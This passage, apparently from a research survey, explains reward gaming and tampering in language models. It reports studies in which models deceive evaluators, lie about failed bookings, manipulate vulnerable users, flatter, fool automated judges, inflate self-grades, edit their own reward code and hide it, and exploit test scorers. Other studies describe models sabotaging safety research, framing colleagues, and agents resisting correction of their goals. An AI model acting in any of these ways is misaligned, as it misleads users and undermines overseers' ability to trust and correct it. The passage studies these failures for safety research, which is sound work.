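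The evaluators' comments show how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model often argued for a wrong answer incoherently, sometimes defending one choice and then the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them relied on their own tests, which the programs could often pass. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

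When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on actual correctness, the models got better at the tasks and their mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about seven billion parameters and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the effect may differ in size with other models or with evaluators who have more time.

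This also counts as gaming under the fresh-answer test. The same people judged both models' work, and none of them had taken part in training, so the models could not have changed their standards beforehand. The outputs did give the judges false beliefs, which would count as tampering on the broader reading.

### Training on simulated users

Unlike hired evaluators, users act on a model's answers and may reveal a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a model directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, and these users rated its replies. A training algorithm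 then made the model more likely to give the kinds of reply they rated highly.

The researchers built 28 sub-environments in four settings:

| Setting | Sub-environments | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | A user badly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again | To encourage her |
| Booking assistance | 4 | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, or to discourage her from booking |
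| Advice on an action | 8 | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks so that she goes ahead |
| Political questions | 4 | A user's question reveals her opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model behaved well except in some cases where it advised users on an action. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then got worse. The booking assistant learned to lie about failed bookings because users gave a thumbs-down when it admitted the failure. Users would discover the lie only after they had rated the conversation. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

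These settings involve different kinds of influence. In therapy talk and political questions, the model exploited the simulated users' existing bias toward encouragement or agreement. The false booking confirmation resembles a photograph held in front of a camera, because the model controls what the user sees and she bases her rating on that. Advice on an action comes closest to changing the rater. The model's first reply affects what the user does, and the simulation then gives her a good experience, which raises her later rating in the same conversation.

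#### Two per cent of users

In the first experiments, all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population in which most users disliked encouragement of harmful behaviour. The users' background descriptions implied that some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

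Training on approval favours a model that treats susceptible users differently, and a developer might not notice. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible. They always approve of encouragement and never of good advice, while all other users do the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone gets a thumbs-up from 2%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives the rest good advice gets a thumbs-up from everyone. This model harms 2% of users, but the developer's chart shows only a rise in approval from 98% to 100%.

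Standard tests would not reveal the problem either, because the trained models usually scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference in scores, presumably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the behaviour.

The researchers also let a therapy-talk model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when this required misreading the user's situation. It sometimes openly proposed manipulating the user for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues do not treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

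#### Safety data and filtering

Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. In the first, the researchers added ordinary safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly fell. The model's benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In the second, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it could stop the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such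 weather. This was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognise as harmful.

#### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly because it would be unethical to give people such advice. They acknowledge that their simulated feedback is unrepresentative in some settings, and describe the setup in which users ask for advice on an action as unrealistic. Their main defence is the 2% result, because if a model can find and exploit a very small group, the simulation only has to resemble a few real people. They also argue that the experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators, was a harder case, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it.

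The defence is reasonable, but simulated users probably make targeting easier. They react consistently and rate their conversations, whereas real users rate few messages and do so for many reasons. The model could also read descriptions of the users' characters. Williams and colleagues report that the model targeted gullible users even when it was not told they were gullible, but it still needed some other cue to tell the groups apart.

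A simulated user also can't grow dependent on a chatbot over several months, because each conversation lasts only one or two turns. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so better methods might give a different result. The study is strong evidence that training finds exploitable feedback where it exists, but it can't show how many people give such feedback or whether a model could cause more people to give it.

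### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed model provides evidence from real users, though without an experiment's controls. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

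OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, published on 2 May, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward signal from users' ratings. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

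Giving users' ratings more weight can make training favour agreement, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeing answer, while users rate the agreeing answer 1 point higher. If the ratings are added to the main signal with a weight of 0.25, the correction still leads by 0.25 points. At a weight of 0.75, the agreeing answer leads by 0.25 points.

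OpenAI did not catch the model's sycophancy before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight. Part of the evidence from this user trial was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had entered the training reward, and a trial of this kind can't detect a bias that it shares with the reward.

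The episode looks like gaming. OpenAI says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, a preference users had before the update, and the update was in use for only a few days. Neither account contains evidence that it changed what users wanted. The accounts also don't isolate the cause, since OpenAI released the changes together and calls its explanation an early assessment.

As a remedy, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing people, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories. If users come to depend on praise, they may be more satisfied with an assistant that supplies it.

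### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI also promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. Independent tests continued to find sycophancy in OpenAI's models and in others. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these cases, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them.

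By October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. They examined how answers change when an assistant knows something about the user. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation, even one with someone else, also increased it, while a long stretch of unrelated analytical text reduced it slightly. Current assistants therefore still agree too readily in some circumstances, and personalisation features can make this worse. A model can use the profile, much like the character descriptions in therapy talk, to infer which answer the user is likely to welcome.

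### Whether agreement changes the person who receives it

Tests like these examine models' answers but not how people perceive them. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed methods for measuring sycophancy, such as giving the model a fictional user's biography or asking it "Are you sure?". None of these methods measured how people perceive the behaviour. The word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win someone's favour, so they recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for results that involve no human judgement. The gap is especially serious for a claim of tampering, which requires evidence about the person as well as the answers.

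Several later experiments do measure people's reactions. In the main experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with an AI model instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Participants who received the sycophantic version, which treated their behaviour as justified, rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

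The experiment shows that the replies changed people's beliefs about their own conduct, but not whether that change raised the ratings. Participants may have just enjoyed being told they were right, which would be gaming. Or the conversation may have convinced them, so that an answer taking their side now seemed better reasoned, in which case it changed the raters. Asking participants afterwards to rate a new, unattributed answer about the same conflict could separate these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues asked only about the model that participants had just used. The comparison also combines the effects of support and criticism, because the other version told people they were wrong.

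People may not recognise sycophancy. Participants described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the other model. A measure based only on perceived flattery would therefore miss some cases that affect people's judgement.

A more flattering AI does not always get higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed topics with an objective AI, an ordinary one or one of two sycophantic ones, and rated it on five-point scales. The more sycophantic of those two scored 4.47 for respect, compared with 3.66 for the objective AI. But the ordinary AI had the highest average scores for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. Participants changed their numerical opinion on the topic in about 37% of discussions, which averaged fewer than four exchanges.

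*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants that looked for lasting effects. One group had no AI. The others held 12 conversations about personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The neutral version is a better comparison than the critical one Cheng and colleagues used, because it neither endorsed nor opposed what people said. GPT-4o tended to affirm users even without being told to, so the researchers used a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral version's replies.

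People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions was also slightly lower (5.51 versus 5.70), although participants spent no less time with other people. The researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well participants felt other people understood them, and the sycophantic AI did not make people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral one did.

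These small changes in what people want and in how they see their relationships go beyond exploiting a fixed taste, though such a taste also plays a part. In a separate experiment, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that its advice was the most useful. Their preference probably existed beforehand, since the conversations were so short.

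The ratings from the three-week experiment come closest to showing whether a sycophantic assistant can raise its own later scores. After each session, participants rated how well the AI had understood them. The sycophantic version's scores started higher than the neutral version's and rose faster. Its instructions never changed, and it remembered nothing from earlier conversations, so the increase must have come from a change in the participants. They may have judged the replies more generously, or learned to describe their problems in ways that drew better replies.

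Only participants' ratings of how well understood they felt rose over time. Participants found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one throughout, but no more so in the third week than in the first. A developer who used helpfulness ratings as the reward would therefore have rewarded the model for matching preferences users already had, with no additional reward for any change in those users. If the reward had been how well understood users felt, later conversations would have received higher rewards than early ones.

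## Automated judges, and whether flattery leads to editing

Developers often need scores for more answers than people could read, so they replace human raters with an *automated judge*, a language model that scores another model's outputs. If the judge's weights stay fixed and it reads each answer separately, no answer can affect how it scores later ones. But the judge still reads text that the policy wrote, and a sentence in that text can inform it, mislead it or make it malfunction, much as a strange string of characters can crash a program.

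### Approval for answers that contain nothing

Judging looks easiest when a correct answer is available. The judge receives a question, the policy's response and a reference answer, and replies "yes" if the response matches the reference and "no" otherwise. The policy's reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of this kind that collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and announced a solution without giving one, yet the judge kept approving them. The researchers then tried ten trivial responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. None contained an answer, so every approval was a mistake.

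| Judge | Average false approval | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Grading ordinary answers well did little to prevent a judge from approving empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but it approved two-thirds of the empty responses. Leaving the question out of its prompt cut its false approval rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero. The responses and reference answers hadn't changed, so the responses alone can't have caused the false approvals.

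To build the retrained judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The retrained judge rejected almost all the trivial responses, though none of them had appeared in its training data. It also agreed with human graders slightly better than Qwen2.5-72B did.

### Which flaws a policy finds

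A judge can have many flaws that no policy ever exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first from a quantity they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces a trivial pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. One that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times, so the policy should learn it sooner. The same reasoning explained why training reinforces compliments more strongly than database edits, which an assistant rarely tries.

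Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges, and in 12 of them the policy exploited a flaw. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training to get these results. Without this, the policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses and exploited nothing within 300 steps.

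Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces each accepted response by an amount that depends on the fraction $q$ of the group that the judge accepts:

$$\text{advantage} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted response if it accepts six. A response that fools the judge therefore gets the largest advantage where honest attempts usually fail.

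Judges with higher ordinary accuracy were not always safer. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Another judge accepted almost none of the patterns, and no policy exploited it.

### Answers that argue for themselves

Some exploits involve claims that a person could check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on tasks without a single correct answer, using small judges that imitated a larger one. When the small judge scored without reasoning, its scores rose during training while the larger judge's scores eventually fell. When the small judge reasoned before scoring, both judges' scores rose, so training appeared to succeed.

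When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to refuse the request, justify the refusal with an invented usage rule, and add an assessment that refusing was right. The larger judge gave these refusals high scores even though its instructions included a rule meant to stop such tricks. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also gave them high scores. On a creative writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, one small policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

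### A model that grades its own work

A developer can also let a model act as its own judge. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. They compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model gave no grade and its reward was an external score.
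- In the "honest" condition, the model graded its answer from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

The best policy under self-grading is always to write a grade of 1. If an honest grade averages at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1, this policy earns on average at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more at each step. Writing a 1 now doesn't reduce later reward, so the policy is best for any optimisation horizon.

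During training on summaries, Llama's reward under self-grading rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries it reached about 0.92 under self-grading and about 0.55 in the honest condition. For film reviews it was only about 0.20 even under self-grading. Mistral inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can learn to do both.

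The external score for summaries counts how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference, so a good summary in different words scores well below 1. Part of the 0.55 may therefore reflect a harsh measure rather than overconfidence. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because the models graded themselves in the same way in both and only the reward differed.

### Persuasion, gaming or input tampering

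An answer that fools a fixed judge does not change the reward process, so both the empty responses and the invented rules are gaming. If developers retrained the judge on its own verdicts or gave it a memory, an answer could change how the judge scored other answers, which would be much more like changing a rater's standards.

Gaming a judge can still resemble either persuasion or a malfunction. One way to tell them apart is to change what the text claims while keeping its form. If an engineer gives the judge the real usage rules and it then rejects the refusals, it had been relying on the false claim. If it still approves them, the claim probably had little effect. The empty responses make no claim at all, which points to a malfunction. However, GPT-4o still wrongly approved a near-synonym of one of the phrases on 16% of school arithmetic questions, so it was responding to more than an exact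 string of characters. A joke that puts a rater in a generous mood is similar, since it works through its meaning without giving her a reason for a higher score.

Malfunctions and false beliefs need different repairs. Zhao and colleagues showed that examples of bad answers can correct a judge's malfunction, but a judge that believes false claims needs a way to check them.

Input tampering becomes possible when a judge reads evidence about the work instead of the work itself. A judge scoring a poem has the whole poem, but one scoring a server repair may have only the agent's report. A false report is like a photograph held in front of a camera, because unlike an honest report, it would stay the same if someone broke the server again.

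By that test, a self-grade is input tampering if the designers meant it to measure the answer's quality, because the trained model gives itself a high grade whatever the quality. Africa and Ting take this view and call it wireheading. But the model did not change the scoring rule, so someone who looks only at that rule would call the behavior gaming.

An agent with access to files may combine several exploits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that used a judge's scores to improve its own prompts and learned to fill its explanations with technical terms that the judge scored highly. In early tests without a sandbox, the agents also opened stored results and copied the expected answers. Neither exploit changed the scoring, but an agent that can open such files may need only one more permission to edit them.

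### From flattery to editing the reward

A model that has learned to flatter might be more likely to edit its reward when it gets the chance. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested this with a series of training environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded the model for repeating a user's political views. A later one let it alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear complete. Finally, the researchers gave the model a copy of its own training code, including the part that computed its reward, but never trained it in that setting.

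The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of these it also tried to hide the change. A control model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate it would have done so about 137 times, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Training against sycophancy substantially reduced the editing but did not eliminate it. General training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference. These results suggest that the flattery and the editing had something in common.

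The experiment doesn't show that flattery alone leads to editing. Learning to flatter made the model more likely to alter the checklist, and learning to alter the checklist made it more likely to edit the reward. Altering a checklist already falsifies a record, so it is much closer to editing the reward than flattery is. Anthropic also told the model it was in training and gave it a private place to plan, and Anthropic made no claim about how often deployed models would behave this way.

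However, the low rate is not a safe upper limit, because it describes a model that had never been rewarded for editing. If further training had rewarded successful edits, 10,000 attempts would have included about 14 successful edits to reinforce. The figure also comes from models that were much less able to act on their own than the agents that worked together to fool a scorer in July 2026.

### From coding exploits to wider misconduct

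Later experiments mostly begin with exploits in coding tasks instead of flattery. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to cheat in the company's real training environments also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. The models learned to cheat in most runs, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. When the prompt described the exploits, the most affected models had combined misconduct scores of 4.0% to 6.4% across several tests. When the models had learned about the exploits from invented documents, the scores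 ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test, in which an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One model did so 65% of the time. In a setting that combined the two methods, the largest model became less misaligned.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Only the runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned. But when they told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case, it learned to cheat just as thoroughly and behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, had no measurable benefit when Golechha and colleagues tried it on their models.

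Jose and Stastny's result is hard to explain as a pure desire for reward, because cheating earned the same reward with and without the special prompt, and framing a colleague earned none in either case. A better explanation is that the model already associated cheating with bad conduct in general, and the prompt weakened this association during training. The model's stated approval of cheating is not enough to explain the effect, because when the researchers instead trained it beforehand on documents that praised cheating, it described cheating favourably and then became even more misaligned.

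### One tendency or several habits

A model that both flatters and edits might have learned a general tendency to pursue its score, or it might have learned two separate habits because the same training rewarded both. If it has a general tendency, its behavior should change when it comes to believe that the grader wants something else. If it has two fixed habits, it should continue to flatter and edit as before.

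Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this by training two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards a feature $f$, such as a style of writing code, while the developer prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

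$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the copies use the feature 90% and 20% of the time, the gap is 70 points. The gap is zero if the model has a fixed coding habit, and negative if it follows its developer instead.

The gap generally grew between early and late in a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, the average gap for one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose far less in a second model, Kimi K2.5, so learning to cheat does not always produce a strong general tendency. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat by following a narrow rule, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards.

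A model that follows a grader's preferences doesn't need to change the grader. When a late checkpoint of an OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number, it noticed stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It answered 4 to satisfy the apparent grader and altered nothing. The same tendency would lead a model to flatter a rater who rewards flattery, but editing would require the model to look for ways to change the score when compliance isn't enough.

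Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied models that could both exploit a scorer and interfere with it. In their coding tasks, a model could cheat by writing a program that ended before the tests ran, by returning an object that compared as equal to any correct answer, or by adding a configuration file that the testing software loads. Adding the file is direct influence on the scoring. By about step 47, their main model's answers to questions about its own work showed that it could predict what the scorer would accept, and by about step 103 they showed that it could reason about exploits. It began cheating frequently at about step 164.

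They then blocked two of the three methods at a time. Within 60 more steps, the model was using the remaining method in 49% to 61% of its programs. It switched to the configuration file about as readily as to the other methods, so the distinction between gaming and tampering did little to restrain it. This doesn't prove that the model had a general aim, because continued training would also strengthen whichever separate habit still earned a reward.

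When the researchers switched to a reward for correct programs, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model still knew the exploits and could explain them. After they restored the flawed scorer, frequent cheating returned in 22 steps. Across saved versions of the model, knowledge of the exploits also correlated with misconduct outside coding, but the researchers did not show that it caused the misconduct.

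A model can know how to cheat without being inclined to do it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models trained on examples of exploits each found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when asked to look for them. Without being asked, one exploited about 25% of cases and the other fewer than 5%. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as training went on, but successful cheating stayed very rare and the model showed no sign of being generally malicious.

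The grader gap is the strongest evidence for a general tendency, because the researchers changed what the model believed and its behaviour changed accordingly. The case for separate habits rests on how unevenly cheating spreads from one model to another. Models probably have both a general tendency and separate habits, in proportions that depend on the model and its training. Anthropic's 2024 experiment is the most direct evidence discussed here that flattery leads to editing, and removing the flattery in that experiment left some of the editing in place.

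## Designs meant to remove the incentive, and whether they work for people as well as code

Developers can train a model not to flatter people or edit its scoring code only if they can recognise the behaviour. Another approach is to change what the agent maximises, so that it gains nothing by influencing its reward process. In a causal influence diagram, the aim is to leave no directed path from the agent's decision through the protected variable to its reward. Researchers have proposed several such objectives, mostly with a scoring program in mind. A person can replace the program in the diagram, but the assumptions behind the objective may be false for a person.

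### Judging the future by the current rule

A standard agent adds up the rewards it will actually receive, each computed by the rule in force at the time. It could instead judge all future states by the rule in force when it makes its decision. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimisation*. At step $k$, the objective changes as follows:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_k)$$

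The second sum doesn't include later rules, so the agent can't raise the sum by making those rules give higher rewards. The agent can't change $\Theta^R_k$ either, because that rule was in place before the decision.

Later rules can still matter to the agent because they determine what it will do later. Suppose that it gets points for rocks today and the user corrects the rule tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent will push the rocks back out of the goal area to make room for diamonds, which is a loss by today's rule. Everitt and colleagues call such reversals *time-inconsistency* (TI) and describe two kinds of agent:

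- A *TI-considering* agent expects its later actions to follow the later rule, and plans around this.
- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would follow today's rule forever.

The TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents behave differently in the gridworld whose settings start out reversed. The optimal TI-considering agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the squares that hold the settings. Protecting its rule from correction in this way counts as tampering. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also concludes that such agents resist modification. The TI-ignoring agent sets out to gather rocks too, but it has no reason to walk around the user, who stands on the shortest route. Reaching the user corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers diamonds as intended. A designer might still prefer the TI-considering agent if protecting the rule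 from accidents mattered more than letting the user change it.

The TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the rule, assuming that the reward for a future state doesn't depend on which rule is in force by then and that the rule is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example where privacy fails, in which an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

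A scoring program on a separate computer is close to private, meaning that it affects little besides the score, but a person's preferences also guide what she does. Suppose the summarising assistant judges all its future work by its rater's present standard, which is completeness. By that standard, its summaries score 6 for long reports and 9 for short ones. The rater now gives it long reports, but she would choose short ones if she came to value brevity. The assistant would therefore still have an incentive to change her preferences.

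```
assistant's ────> rater's later ────> reports she ────> later summaries, scored
  output             standard           chooses         by her present standard
```

The assistant can therefore raise its score from 6 to 9 by teaching her to value brevity, even though the objective never uses her new standard for scoring. Her later standard no longer affects the reward directly, but it still affects it through her behaviour.

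The other assumption fails for people who have preferences about their own preferences. The researcher who would like to enjoy mushrooms cares now about what he will want later, so he can't judge the future by his present preferences without taking his later tastes into account. Even where both assumptions hold, the agent still has the same weakness as objectives based on initial preferences, because it serves whatever views a person holds when it makes its plan.

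*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea into a filter on what an agent learns from. When a reward differs from what the agent predicted, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both copies by the agent's current estimate of value and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In the paper's version of the rocks-and-diamonds game, a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10 points instead of −1. The copy that learns from this pushes rocks and scores low by the current estimate, so the program discards the experience and the agent never learns to exploit the switch.

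The filter prevented exploitation in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, and the agents did about as well as ones trained on the true reward. Freezing the learned reward model after its initial training worked equally well in five of the seven tasks. If the estimate of value is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the agent is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than $2\epsilon$.

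To get an accurate estimate, the agent must start with data in which nobody has exploited the reward. In one test, the filter didn't help without such data. The researchers collected it by removing the exploit from the environment or by having the agent act at random. Such data would be hard to get for a person whose tastes a feed has shaped for years. The filter also can't distinguish a corrupted reward from a change of mind. If a user really stopped wanting rocks and started wanting diamonds, learning from her new ratings would lead to behaviour that the old estimate scores badly, so the agent would tend to discard those ratings.

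### Learning a reward function that the agent cannot steer

An agent could instead treat what people tell it as evidence about a reward function that it can't change. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what this requires. Its main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is the easier career, so the child can earn 10 points if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor".

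Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her reduced its reward by one point under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process *riggable* because the reward function the agent expects to learn depends on its actions.

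A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. If $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ stands for a possible environment, then

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions affect how much it learns about $\mu$, but not which reward function goes with each $\mu$. If the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know what they think, its learning is uninfluenceable, because both parents would give the same answer.

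An unriggable process can still leave an agent with an incentive to influence its reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The process is unriggable because the agent has a one-half probability of being rewarded for a white win and a one-half probability of being rewarded for a black win, whether or not it makes the swap. The agent will swap the rewards anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

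A riggable agent may also avoid learning its reward function. In a gridworld version of the career example, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor". Until it asked one of them, it gave the doctor and banker reward functions a weight of one half each. So it avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money. It valued this result at 4.9 points, but the result was worth −0.1 under the reward function that either parent would have given it.

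They show that counterfactuals can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the note itself. If they instead tell it to maximise what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging a note doesn't help, because the forgery isn't evidence of what the person would have written. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar agent that predicts what its reward function would have become under a safe policy. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function, so it gathers diamonds.

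This design prevents the agent's actions from influencing the rule that scores them, but the agent still has an incentive to get information. That incentive is usually welcome, since the agent tries to find out what people want. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it could also lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

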